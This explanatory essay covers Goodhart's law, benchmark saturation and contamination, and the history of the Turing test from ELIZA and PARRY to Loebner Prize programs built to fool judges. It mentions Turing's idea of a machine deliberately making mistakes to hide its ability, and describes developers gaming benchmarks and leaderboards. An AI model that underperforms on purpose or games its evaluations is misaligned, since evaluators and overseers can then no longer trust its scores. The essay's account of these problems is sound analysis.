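# The Turing test and Goodhart's law: what a test still shows once developers aim to pass it

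## Targets, proxies and why a high score can mislead

The Turing test is a way of judging a machine by its conversation. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden witness, which may be a person or a program, and then decides which it was. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. Programmers later wrote software specifically to pass it. In 2014 the organisers of one contest announced that a chatbot posing as a child had passed. In 2025 interrogators who questioned a person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 side by side picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the person.

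GPT-4.5 is a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. That text, called the prompt, can include a question, the conversation so far, or instructions about how to behave.

What the 2025 result shows about machine intelligence depends on how it came about. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure tends to become less reliable when people aim for it, which is one reason to be suspicious of the result. But a machine can also score well because it has the ability the test is meant to measure, and distinguishing the two cases requires a few terms.

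### An inspector with twenty questions

Suppose a school inspector wants to know whether ten-year-olds can do arithmetic. She cannot test them on every possible sum, so once a year she gives each class the same twenty questions and counts the right answers. Arithmetic ability is her *target*, the quality she wants to measure, and the number of right answers is her *proxy*, the quantity she scores instead. Because every school gets the same questions under the same rules, the test is also a *benchmark*, which in AI means any fixed procedure or set of tasks that gives different systems comparable scores.

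At first the inspector's proxy works well, because teachers cover arithmetic broadly and children who know more of it get more answers right. Then the head teacher's job comes to depend on the result, and the school starts teaching only the kinds of question the inspector asks. The counts go up, but some children who can fill in 7 × 8 on the inspector's sheet can't work out what eight tickets cost at seven pounds each. The sheet is the same and the count is still accurate, but the score has lost *construct validity*, the degree to which it supports the conclusion that someone draws from it about the target.

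A few years later, every school scores nineteen or twenty. The test has reached *saturation*, meaning the best scores are so close to the maximum, or to each other, that the test no longer distinguishes between the top schools.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart, who served as chief adviser to the Bank of England, was concerned with monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation and began to target the quantity of money, which they thought they might manage more directly. That quantity can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other upheavals of 1973 and 1974 could explain some of this. But by his own account, reposted on a blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart was struck that the breakdown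 seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. In July 1975 he told a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...".

He meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on some limited observation and no deeper theory. Its point is narrower than people often suppose. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the regularities are real, but they hold under the institutions of their time and can fail when those institutions change. Such change is easy in finance. According to a reference book quoted by McIntyre (2000), financial institutions can readily devise new types of asset, so money can move out of whatever category the authorities have decided to control. Goodhart added that the authorities also adjust their behaviour. Once they have announced a goal, they like to show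 that they have met it, and may ignore manipulation of the figures when they see it.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar idea while studying social programmes, possibly before Goodhart. His 1976 paper, reprinted as Campbell (2011), sets out what he called two "pessimistic laws". The more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor. He found both effects in some American police departments that faced pressure over their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers could corrupt the figure by not recording a complaint until they had solved it. They could also corrupt the justice process itself by offering a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including, it seems, some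 that he had not committed.

The effects described by Campbell's laws also vary in degree. Campbell observed that people in Chicago trusted the census more than the vote count, although officials took far more elaborate precautions over the vote. He thought people were right to do so, because jobs, money and power had always depended on the votes, while hardly anything political had depended on the census until recently.

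The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern published the sentence that most people now know as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a ...". It appeared in *'Improving ratings'*, her 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities, where she was following the work of Keith Hoskin. Her "target" is the number that people aim at, which is the inspector's proxy for quality. She also applied the idea to examinations, writing that the more everyone expects students to get an upper second-class degree, the less the degree distinguishes one student from another.

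These are three different claims. Goodhart's is about a statistical relationship that an authority tries to use for control. Campbell's is about people under pressure. It treats the effect as a matter of degree and adds that the activity being measured is itself damaged, which Goodhart's remark leaves out. Strathern's applies to any measure and doesn't allow for degrees. Writers often conflate the three. For example, *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of research on evaluating language models, presents Strathern's wording as the law that came out of economic policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) suggests that repeated retelling has made the meaning ambiguous, and sorts the failures into distinct kinds, which it describes mathematically.

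A proxy tends to stop tracking its target once people optimise for the proxy. Taken literally, Strathern's sentence is too strong, because it implies that no examination people revise for is a good measure. The effect can be weak or strong, and in a given case it may be absent, so a claim that a particular test has fallen to Goodhart's law needs evidence beyond the fact that people were trying to pass it.

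### Four explanations of a high score

A class or an AI system that gets nineteen out of twenty may have the quality the test is meant to measure. Children do learn arithmetic, and preparing for a test in a subject is one way to learn it, though discussions of Goodhart's law can make this easy to forget.

A system may also score well because someone fitted it to the test. In AI, *direct optimisation* means designing, training, prompting or selecting a system to raise its score on a given test. Selection is the least obvious of these methods. On the site Chatbot Arena, visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for one. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) describes research which found that some companies privately tried many variants of a model there and published only the best performer. A company can rank higher this way without improving any single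 variant.

The test items may also have leaked. Campbell describes an experiment in Texarkana in which private contractors taught struggling pupils and were paid according to how much the pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. They replied that the agreed goal was a better score on that one test, and that they had achieved it. Most people thought this scandalous, but Campbell noted that people still disagreed about whether it was acceptable to coach pupils on *similar* items from other tests. That disagreement suggests that there is no sharp line between leaking items and fitting to the test, or between fitting to the test and ordinary teaching.

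For language models, the equivalent of a leak is *contamination*, the presence of test items or their answers in the training data. It can happen without anyone cheating, because models learn from text gathered across the web, which includes many tests. One way to check for it is to hide a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and have the model fill it in. Landgrebe and Smith report that some commercial models could do this. Their success is hard to explain unless the question was in their training data.

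Finally, the scoring may be faulty. When one language model marks another's answers, for example, the marker tends to favour longer ones. Faults can also lower scores, and a single benchmark can have errors in both directions. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real programming problems on which the best systems reached about 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its problems and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected working solutions. The auditors had picked problems that a strong model kept failing, so the share for the whole benchmark would presumably be lower. The audit also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, which raised scores. Landgrebe and Smith cite this episode to support their thesis that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. It is too weak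 to support that thesis, because a compromised test is poor evidence of whether a system has an ability or lacks it.

### Why saturation does not settle it

When every school scores nineteen or twenty, all four explanations are still possible. The schools may all teach arithmetic well or all drill the same question types, a copy of the paper may have circulated, or the inspector may be marking generously.

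Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 widely used AI benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and found that 29 showed high or very high saturation on the index they devised. Ulurmak and Kurban, who summarise the finding, caution that saturation makes small differences between the leading systems hard to interpret but does not prove the benchmark invalid. A benchmark can also be saturated without scores near 100%. If some of its items reject correct answers, for instance, the best systems will bunch together at whatever level the sound items allow.

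### Transfer as the check

The inspector's obvious next step is to ask new questions that check for *transfer*, which is success on tasks that the system was not prepared for and that the test did not contain. This is the natural check because people who rely on a score nearly always care about more than the test. Her choice of questions matters because different questions distinguish between different explanations for the score.

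| Explanation of the high score | New questions of the same type | Same subject, different type of test |
|---|---|---|
| The target quality is there | Still high | Still high |
| Fitted to the test | Still high | Lower |
| Items leaked | Lower | Lower |
| Faulty scoring | Unclear until someone checks the marking | Unclear until someone checks the marking |

Real cases mix these, but the pattern is still good enough to work with, and researchers tried it in one school district. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third-grade pupils in a large, poor, unnamed American city. The district switched from one commercial multiple-choice test to another after 1986. Scores were grade equivalents, in which 3.7 is the national average for the spring of third grade and each 0.1 is a month of schooling. The median school's mathematics score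 was 4.25 in the old test's last year, fell to 3.7 when the new test came in, and climbed to 4.3 by 1990.

The district appeared to have recovered. But in 1990 the researchers gave the old test again to 840 pupils in 36 schools, and the median school scored 3.83, or 3.7 against up-to-date national norms. That is about six months of schooling below its result on the test that teachers were then preparing pupils for. Among the roughly 750 pupils who took both tests, the gap was seven months.

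Koretz and colleagues checked whether pupils had made little effort on a test that carried no consequences, or whether teachers had drilled them on particular items. They gave other pupils a parallel form of the district's current test, with different questions built to the same design. Mathematics scores came within a month of the official ones, at 4.8 against 4.9. Neither low effort nor drilling on particular items is therefore a likely explanation, although the researchers could not rule out that practice had masked a small effect of either. The remaining explanation appears to be fitting, meaning that pupils had learned the kind of mathematics that one test contained, in the form in which it appeared there.

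The reading results were less clear. In grade equivalents, the median pupil did as well on the old test as on the new one, but the median school's score on the old test had fallen by four months since 1986. Reading scores on the new test had barely risen over that period, so there was less of a gain to explain.

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, an article sceptical of the idea that high stakes inflate scores, objects that the evidence for it is thin and relies heavily on this one unidentified district and its unidentified tests. The objection is fair within limits, since anonymity was a condition of access and outsiders cannot easily repeat the work. It limits how far anyone should generalise from the six months. The method is better supported, and others judge scores in the same way. Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*, an article on that city's school reforms, describes inflated scores as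 ones that do not carry over to other tests.

A lower score on a new test may only mean that the test is more difficult. Koretz and colleagues built another test that covered the same content as the district's in a different format, and they knew that pupils might find its open-ended questions harder however they had been taught. They therefore calibrated it in two other districts, neither of which had both high stakes and the same official test. Mathematics scores still came out lower. AI developers have seldom had such a well-controlled comparison. SWE-bench Pro, a successor to the audited programming benchmark, drew on code chosen to limit contamination. Leading models scored roughly 23% on it at its release, when comparable models were scoring above 70% on the older benchmark. But its designers had also deliberately made the tasks longer and harder, and the two percentages alone are not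 enough to tell how much of the drop came from the added difficulty.

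## Turing's proposal and the first programs taken for people, 1950 to 1981

In the test that Alan Turing proposed, an interrogator can ask about anything and follow up any answer. Preparation should therefore help much less than it helps a school whose inspector always asks the same twenty questions.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) called the question whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a question about a game.

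### The imitation game

Turing first described the game without a machine. An interrogator in a separate room questions a man and a woman, known only as X and Y, and has to decide which is the woman. They exchange typewritten messages so that voices don't reveal the answer. The man tries to cause a wrong decision, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing thought she would probably do best to tell the truth. Insisting that she is the woman doesn't help, because the man can type the same thing.

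Next, a machine takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the interrogator would then "decide wrongly as often" as before. His criterion sets no fixed score. If men fool interrogators in 40 games out of 100, a machine has to fool them in about 40 too.

Turing was inconsistent about whom the machine should imitate. At first it takes the place of a man posing as a woman, but later in the paper the other player is a man, and the machine has to answer as a man would. Kenneth Colby, a Stanford University psychiatrist who went on to run tests of this kind, argued in a draft chapter called *Validation* (1974) that the paper contains two games. In the second, the interrogator has to say which of two witnesses is the human. This is what most people now mean by the Turing test, and it is a *three-party test* because the interrogator compares two witnesses. An interrogator who cannot tell them apart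 can only guess, and will be wrong about half the time.

Turing pointed out that examiners already use a version of the test with a single witness (a *two-party test*) when they question a student aloud to find out whether he understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

### From answers to thought

*Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) sets out Turing's reasoning as a syllogism. People are intelligent, and their conversation is the evidence for it. So if nobody can tell a machine's conversation from a person's, the machine must be intelligent too.

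The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had objected in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that nobody can check this in other people either, so they rely on "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He then imagined an examiner questioning a machine about its sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. When the examiner suggests "a winter's day", the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Jefferson had dismissed the artificial signalling of emotion as "an easy contrivance", which Turing took to mean something like playing back a recording. Turing doubted that Jefferson would say the same of a machine that could keep giving answers like these.

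Failing the test proves much less than passing it. A machine might think so differently from a person that it would fail, just as a man pretending to be a machine would fail because his arithmetic is slow and inaccurate. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but he thought it need not trouble anyone if a machine could play the imitation game well.

### A forecast and an assumption

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, programmers would be able to make computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits play the game well. An average interrogator would then have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. This was a conjecture about progress by around 2000, not the criterion for the test, though some people later used the 30% of wrong identifications as a pass mark. An interrogator who is right 70% of the time can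 still tell the machine from the person, if imperfectly. The prediction would match the criterion only if men posing as women also fooled interrogators 30% of the time, and Turing gave no figure for that.

Turing was more cautious about how a machine should play. He acknowledged that the machine's best strategy might be something other than imitating a man, but thought it "unlikely that there is any great effect of this kind". He offered no argument against the possibility. He did not intend to investigate the theory of the game, and assumed that the best strategy was to try to give the answers a man would naturally give.

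The target is thought, and the proxy is how often the interrogator is wrong. If, as assumed, the surest way to mislead an interrogator is to answer as a thinking person would, the proxy and the target should rise together. But a programmer may find an easier way, such as steering the conversation or giving the interrogator a reason to excuse bad answers. The proxy can then rise without the target.

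Turing expected programmers to aim at the test. To the objection that an interrogator could unmask a machine by its perfect arithmetic, he replied that a machine programmed for the game would "deliberately introduce mistakes" to confuse the interrogator. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks the witness to add 34957 to 70764, and the witness pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621. The correct answer is 105721, and Turing does not comment on the error. Such mistakes fit his assumption that the machine's best strategy is to answer as a person would, but they also mean that a machine can do better on the test by hiding an ability it has.

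### ELIZA and the therapist's role

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, the first program to become famous for its conversation, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he wanted a platform for research into conversation between people and machines.

In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explains the program's method by imagining a foreigner with a good ear but very little English. He hears "It seems that you hate me" and understands only "you" and "me". He can still reply "What makes you think I hate you" without knowing what "hate" means. He drops everything before "you", swaps the pronouns, keeps the word between them and puts a stock phrase in front.

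ELIZA scans a sentence for keywords and picks the highest-ranked one it finds. Each keyword has templates that split the sentence into parts, and each template has rules for reassembling some of those parts into a reply. When the program finds no keyword, it types a generic remark or returns to something the user typed earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user types "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that the user's boyfriend "made you come here". The program has only retrieved one of the user's earlier lines, though the reply looks like insight.

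ELIZA's keywords and rules are stored in a script separate from the program. The best-known script makes ELIZA respond roughly like a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly encourages patients to explore what they have just said. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist is one of the few people who can hold a conversation while seeming to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. ELIZA's users likewise supply the background knowledge and reasoning that the program lacks.

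The best-known evidence that ELIZA could fool people is the story of Weizenbaum's secretary, who asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. The philosopher Ned Block tells the story as an example of human gullibility in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). But by Weizenbaum's own account, quoted in *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, she had watched him work on the program for a long time before she asked to try it, so she presumably knew what it was. Her request is therefore poor evidence that people cannot tell ELIZA from a person, though it is good evidence that they will confide in a program. Block himself thought that ELIZA rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore what it could do, as an interrogator in Turing's game is supposed to. Researchers still use ELIZA as a baseline in that game.

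### PARRY and the psychiatrists

Colby's program, PARRY, played the patient instead of the therapist. Colby and Hilf (1972) describe how it worked in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews ...*. The program checked each sentence for patterns it classed as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. An insult raised a variable called anger, a physical threat raised one called fear, and a third, mistrust, depended on both. Friendly or neutral sentences lowered all three. PARRY then picked a ready-made sentence from a list suited to the topic and the levels of these variables. If it recognised nothing in the input, it asked what the interviewer meant, carried on with the topic or changed the subject, as a suspicious patient might.

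The team first tested whether psychiatrists would find the paranoia convincing. In *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation*, Colby, Hilf and colleagues (1971) had eight psychiatrists each interview a paranoid patient and PARRY by teletype and rate how paranoid each one was. A member of the team corrected the psychiatrists' spelling before their messages reached the program. The team did not tell the psychiatrists that one patient might be a program, because they had found that people who know this ask questions meant to expose the program.

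Another 33 psychiatrists rated transcripts, bringing the total to 41 comparisons. The psychiatrists rated PARRY as more paranoid in 15, the patient as more paranoid in 20, and the two as equal in six. Colby and colleagues took this as evidence of a good simulation, but the near-even split comes partly from pooling two versions of the program. Psychiatrists rated the strong version, which had delusions about the Mafia, as more paranoid than the patient in 11 of 17 comparisons. They rated the weak version as less paranoid in 18 of 24.

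The 1972 study came closer to Turing's question. Colby and Hilf mailed 100 randomly chosen psychiatrists transcripts of paired interviews by the same psychiatrist, one with a patient and one with PARRY. This time they told the judges that one interviewee was a program and asked which. They then asked the same question of 100 computer scientists, who might be better at spotting a program. *Validation* adds a third trial, in which the program ignored the interviewer and typed PARRY's sentences at random.

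| Judges | Program in the transcript | Replies | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists | PARRY | 41 of 100 | 21 (51%) |
| Computer scientists | PARRY | 67 of 100 | 32 (48%) |
| Psychiatrists | PARRY's sentences in random order | 69 of 200 | 34 (49%) |

All three results are what guessing would produce, but the samples were small. For the psychiatrists who judged PARRY itself, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 66%, so they may have had some ability to tell the difference. The judges also couldn't ask questions, and the psychiatrists who conducted the interviews had not been trying to unmask a program. Colby and Hilf acknowledged that PARRY would fail if experts conducted the interviews themselves.

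The random version's success is the most damaging result, and Colby rightly concluded that a test such a poor model can pass is probably weak. He learned more by having psychiatrists rate the interviews on separate dimensions. They gave PARRY significantly higher scores than the patients for failing to understand language, disordered thought and bizarreness, and the random version also scored higher than the patients on all three. The transcripts therefore contained differences between the programs and the patients that did not show up when judges were asked which one was the machine.

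Shieber reports a common explanation that irrelevant and unresponsive answers are typical of paranoia, so the program's failures looked like symptoms. He calls this strategy "parry's finesse". Earlier, while the program was still in development, three clinicians had interviewed versions of it and diagnosed brain damage, a diagnosis that Colby and colleagues traced to the program's poor grasp of language. Weizenbaum mocked the study by announcing a model of autism that never replied and could therefore run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

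The human witness also affects the result. In informal trials, Colby and colleagues found that ordinary judges couldn't tell a person from a program with a limited grasp of language when the person joked or played games instead of answering straightforwardly.

Strictly speaking, PARRY followed the strategy Turing had assumed, which was to give answers that a person might naturally give. But Turing did not specify which person, so a programmer can choose one who is easy to imitate.

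### Block's machine

ELIZA and PARRY benefited from forgiving judges. Block wanted an objection that would hold even against perfect ones, so he took the judge out of the definition. Suppose that conversational intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, whatever they may be. Block argued that even this is not enough:

1. In a test of fixed length, say an hour, there is only a finite number of conversations that people could type.
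2. A large and clever team could in principle list every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. They might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.
3. A very simple machine could converse by using this list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each new remark it searches again for conversations that match everything so far.
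4. This machine can respond sensibly to anything the interrogator types during the hour.
5. The machine is not intelligent, because it only looks things up. Any clever reply is one that a programmer thought of.
6. The capacity to respond sensibly is therefore not sufficient for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

The machine is, in effect, a recording that can handle follow-up questions, a possibility that Turing's reply to Jefferson did not allow for. Block rejected the objection that anything which converses this well is intelligent. He described a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's play is brilliant, but it is no evidence of his own intelligence. Block argued, however, that if engineers build a machine that can learn and solve problems, its intelligence is its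 own.

One objection is that nobody could build such a list. Block himself estimated how long it would be. There are perhaps 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense, a figure he admitted was arbitrary, and an hour's test takes 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. A defender could add that an intelligent system must avoid this explosion of possibilities, but that is a condition on the system's inner workings, so the defender would be conceding Block's point.

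The objection that the list could not exist works better in defence of a more modest claim, that passing is evidence of intelligence but not its definition. Because the list could not exist, a real machine that kept up an hour of unrestricted conversation must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. Even Turing's five minutes would allow about eight sentences at Block's rate, or 10¹²⁰ possible conversations.

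The argument still shows that a pass is convincing only to the extent that other ways of getting it can be ruled out. They are much harder to rule out for a fixed benchmark, since a program could answer all the inspector's questions from a list of only twenty lines. They are also harder to rule out when the program only has to converse as well as most people, who misread sentences, get bored and ramble. Block suggested that such a program might manage with a relatively small store of conversations and a "bag of tricks" like ELIZA's.

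## The Loebner Prize and programs written to win it, 1991 to 2013

A program that used tricks much like ELIZA's won the first public contest based on Turing's test. Hugh Loebner, who manufactured theatre equipment in New York, had promised $100,000 for the first program to pass the full test. Until then, a smaller prize would go each year to the program that seemed most human. The psychologist Robert Epstein organised the first contest, held at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991. The philosopher Daniel Dennett chaired the committee that wrote the rules, and Weizenbaum was a member.

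### The first contest

According to Shieber, who served as a referee, the committee realised early on that no program had a chance of passing the test as Turing had described it. The committee therefore made the test easier in two ways. Each witness would discuss a single topic, and the ten interrogators, whom the organisers called judges, had to keep to that topic. The judges also had to talk as they would to another person, without "trickery or guile".

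The committee recruited judges through a newspaper advertisement and chose people with no special expertise in computer science. It had reason to expect them to be lenient toward the programs. Seibel (1992) reports in *Turing Test, Etc* that applicants chatted with ELIZA at their interviews, on a laptop with no wires attached, and over half said they had been talking to a person.

Each judge talked to the witnesses one at a time, ranked them from least to most human, and drew a line through the ranking to separate the programs from the people. The average rank alone decided the prize, but the line showed which witnesses each judge took for human, which is closer to what Turing asked.

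The committee had planned for six programs and four hidden people, but some of the rented computers failed, and after a delay of almost two hours the committee went ahead with only two people. It also cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven so that journalists could meet their deadlines.

On average, the judges ranked both people above all six programs. PC Therapist, by the New York programmer Joseph Weintraub, came third and won $1,500.

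| Program's topic | Judges who took it for a person, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Whimsical conversation (PC Therapist) | 5 |
| Dissatisfactions in relationships (by Colby, the author of PARRY) | 2 |
| Second-grade school topics (posing as a seven-year-old) | 1 |
| Burgundy wines, dry martinis, small talk (three programs) | 0 |

The judges mistook a program for a person in eight of 60 judgements, or 13%. Without PC Therapist, the figure is three in 50. The judges also made mistakes about people. By Shieber's count, three of them took Cynthia Clay, who talked about Shakespeare, for a computer. At least one did so because they thought no human could know so much about him.

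The shortage of human witnesses probably raised the programs' scores a little. The judges knew that at least two witnesses were human, and exactly two were, so a judge who followed the instructions could not mistake a person for a program without also mistaking a program for a person. Epstein replied that this could have forced only two of the errors, which was roughly what Shieber had suspected. Epstein also pointed out that three of the five judges who took PC Therapist for a person ranked it above at least one of the real people, so those three were not calling it human just to reach the minimum of two.

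### Why whimsy worked

PC Therapist was a descendant of ELIZA. Seibel, who read the transcripts of all 80 conversations, says it stored thousands of quotations and had a few rules for rephrasing a judge's sentence as a question. The rules broke easily. When a judge ended a sentence with "aren't you", the program swapped only some of the pronouns and produced nonsense. At other times it ignored the question. When one judge asked whether it made a living by saying unpredictable things, it answered that hope is better than despair and that it would like a little nap (Discover, 1992).

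An answer like that would be a failure from a program whose topic was Burgundy. But as Shieber observed, whimsical conversation is a style, not a topic, and in Weintraub's version it amounted to a series of non sequiturs. Nonsense therefore fit the program's description, and a judge could take an occasional apt remark as a sign of a mind. PARRY's paranoia had excused its failures in the same way. Epstein told Discover that people tolerate nonsense from poets, wise men and the mentally ill, and still accept them as human.

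One of the judges, Rose-Ann San Martino, told Seibel that she could recognize the programs because they repeated themselves and didn't answer questions. Weintraub's large store of quotations helped his program avoid repetition, and his choice of topic made unanswered questions excusable. San Martino felt that the program had a personality, and was a little sad to learn that it wasn't a person.

The ban on trickery protected the program too. At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub, the program's author, how he would have exposed it, and Weintraub could not think of a permitted way. He first suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program would repeat it later. When Shieber pointed out that this was against the rules, Weintraub suggested asking the same question several times, which the rules also banned. Shieber thought that Weintraub had found a loophole and deserved to win.

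Weintraub also won the next two contests, so the topic of the first doesn't fully explain his success. His topic in the third was "Liberal or Conservative", an ordinary subject. Teacher Magazine's *Answers* (1994) reports that one judge still rated his program more human than two of the five human participants.

### When judges could ask anything

Thomas Whalen won in 1994, when topics were still restricted, with a program designed to answer questions about one subject. In 1995 the organisers let judges raise any subject and ask trick questions. To limit the conversation, Whalen wrote a character with a narrow life, a barely literate cleaner who worked nights and so never saw prime-time television. He also gave the cleaner a story, in which his boss suspected him of stealing a radio. Whalen hoped judges would ask about the story, for which he had prepared answers.

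Whalen's program handled questions about the cleaner's job, for which it had prepared material, but could only say "Huh?" or "I don't know" when a judge asked why he was being so rude. Hutchens (1996), in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating*, considered Whalen's approach more sophisticated than Weintraub's, but Weintraub won again. Whalen, who refused to use non sequiturs, concluded that judges forgave them more readily than "I don't know".

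All the programs did much worse in 1995 than in earlier years. It is hard to know how much of this was due to the free questioning, because the judges had also changed. They now all worked in or around the computer industry, most of them as journalists, and knew how to expose a program. Later results suggest that programs remained weak under open questioning. In 2001 the program ALICE won the annual prize for the second time in a row, but according to jeffy124, in *ALICE Takes Medal At AI Competition*, it did not manage to convince half the judges. PC Therapist had convinced half of its judges ten years earlier, under the easier rules.

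### How HeX answered a judge

Jason Hutchens, a programmer from Perth in Western Australia, won the 1996 contest with a program called HeX. He had entered to show that the contest was futile, and allowed himself one month to write a program that could beat rivals with years of work behind them. He reasoned that if it won, something was wrong with the contest.

Hutchens began by collecting transcripts of every previous contest. He found that most of the judges' questions began with words like "what" or "why", and that most concerned either the judge or the program. Long replies seemed more human than short ones. The biggest giveaway was word-for-word repetition, so he made sure that HeX would not repeat itself in this way.

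When a judge typed a sentence, HeX worked through a fixed sequence of methods until one produced a reply:

1. It looked for keywords and searched a database for a matching reply that it had not yet used. Hutchens wrote these replies, which included jokes and small talk, as if he were in the conversation himself. The judge therefore met a fairly consistent character, a joking Australian who complained about the cold.
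2. It checked for common traps, such as a sum or a nonsense word, and replied with a wisecrack. The judge learned only that the witness wouldn't play along, and plenty of people wouldn't either.
3. It called on MegaHAL, Hutchens's other entry, which generated sentences by choosing each word according to which words had followed the previous two in the text it had learned from. HeX used the result only if it met certain conditions, such as containing at least two keywords. A judge who sees familiar words in a reply is inclined to assume that it is relevant.
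4. It returned the judge's own words inside one of several hundred templates. If the judge asked what a "glooble" was, HeX could say that it didn't know what a glooble was. This sounds like a response to the question, but the program needs no idea of what the question means.
5. If the judge typed nothing, it joked about the silence. If it had no other reply, it might accuse the judge of bad grammar, which gives the judge something to defend. As a last resort it used any babble that MegaHAL produced.

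HeX sometimes added a new subject to its reply, always one for which Hutchens had prepared answers in case the judge took it up. This was probably one of the weaker tricks, since Whalen had found that judges preferred their own subjects to those a program introduced.

Judges could watch each message appear as the witness typed it, so Hutchens also gave HeX typing errors, pauses for thought and a limited typing speed to make them picture a person at a keyboard. Slow typing could also leave less time for questions. An earlier contestant had made a program type so slowly that a judge could ask only one or two. But imitating a typist could also expose a program. Seibel describes one that went back over a typing error and then entered the right letters at ten times the speed a person could manage. Turing had specified typed messages so that judges would consider only the words, but the visible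 keystrokes gave them other clues.

HeX is a clear case of direct optimisation. Hutchens based its design on what earlier judges had asked and what had given earlier programs away, and he called his entries "glorious hacks". It is less clearly a case of Goodhart's law, because there is little sign that the annual ranking ever tracked intelligence. An ELIZA-like program, for example, had won the first contest. To win, HeX only had to seem more human than the other programs, which is not the same as passing the Turing test.

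### Springs and airfoils

Shieber thought a prize can advance a technology if its purpose is clear and the task lies just beyond what engineers can already do. His model was the Kremer prize, which offered £5,000 in 1959 for flying a half-mile figure of eight under human power. Hardly anyone was working on the problem, and the basic science already existed. A team led by Paul MacCready won in 1977 with the Gossamer Condor.

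Shieber imagined an annual prize for the highest human-powered flight, set up in 1492, to show what happens when the science does not exist. The first winner is a man with springs on his shoes. Nobody can invent the airfoil, the shape that gives a wing its lift, in a year, so everyone builds bigger springs for the next contest. Twenty-five years later, the head of the prize committee reports little progress in flight. After the 1991 contest, Epstein had similarly pointed out how little conversation programs had improved on ELIZA.

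Shieber also didn't think that better rules would help. Limiting the topic doesn't make the task any simpler, just as Charles Babbage's calculating machines would have been no easier to build if they had only had to multiply even numbers. The limit is also hard to apply. One referee wanted to exclude a question about the marmosets in Washington's zoo, which could be considered a question about Washington or about marmosets. But if organisers restrict the task enough for existing programs to manage it, engineers will find shortcuts that work only on that task. Shieber had seen this at the Message Understanding Conferences, where research groups competing to extract information from text had moved over several years towards simpler methods such as spotting keywords. He concluded that behavioural tests of intelligence were "either too hard for a prize or too rewarding of incidentals". He proposed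 that a committee should instead reward particular discoveries for their originality and importance, as the Nobel committees do.

In his published reply, *Why a Loebner Prize*, Loebner says that his main purpose was to develop the test itself, which philosophers had discussed for decades without running. This overlooks Colby's trials, but the contest did reveal practical faults that discussion had not. It exposed the problems with restricted topics, and the organisers removed the restriction. Loebner took the word "Lessons" at the start of the title of Shieber's article as proof that the contest was advancing the study of the test.

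Loebner also wanted to advance AI, and he argued that an annual prize would help because researchers with long-term plans could count on a contest when they were ready. He thought the contest might also be useful in unexpected ways. He recalled that Mozart had complained of a sore backside after riding to Vienna in a mail coach, and suggested that coaches might have had better suspension if inventors had tried to fly with springs.

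The argument about long-term plans is weak. A dependable prize lets researchers wait, but it pays them nothing until their program seems more human than that year's trick-based programs, and Hutchens put together a winning one in a month. The argument from side benefits is stronger. Even Hutchens thought the contest might lead to a few advances in software for querying databases in ordinary language, though that would be a small benefit from a contest meant to advance AI.

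Most AI researchers stayed away from the contest. According to Salon (2003), the field's establishment had for over a decade put more effort into explaining why the Turing test was irrelevant than into passing it. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, offered $100 to anyone who could stop Loebner from holding the contest. Loebner replied that the contest would end when a program won the grand prize, so Minsky would owe the winner $100 and was therefore a co-sponsor.

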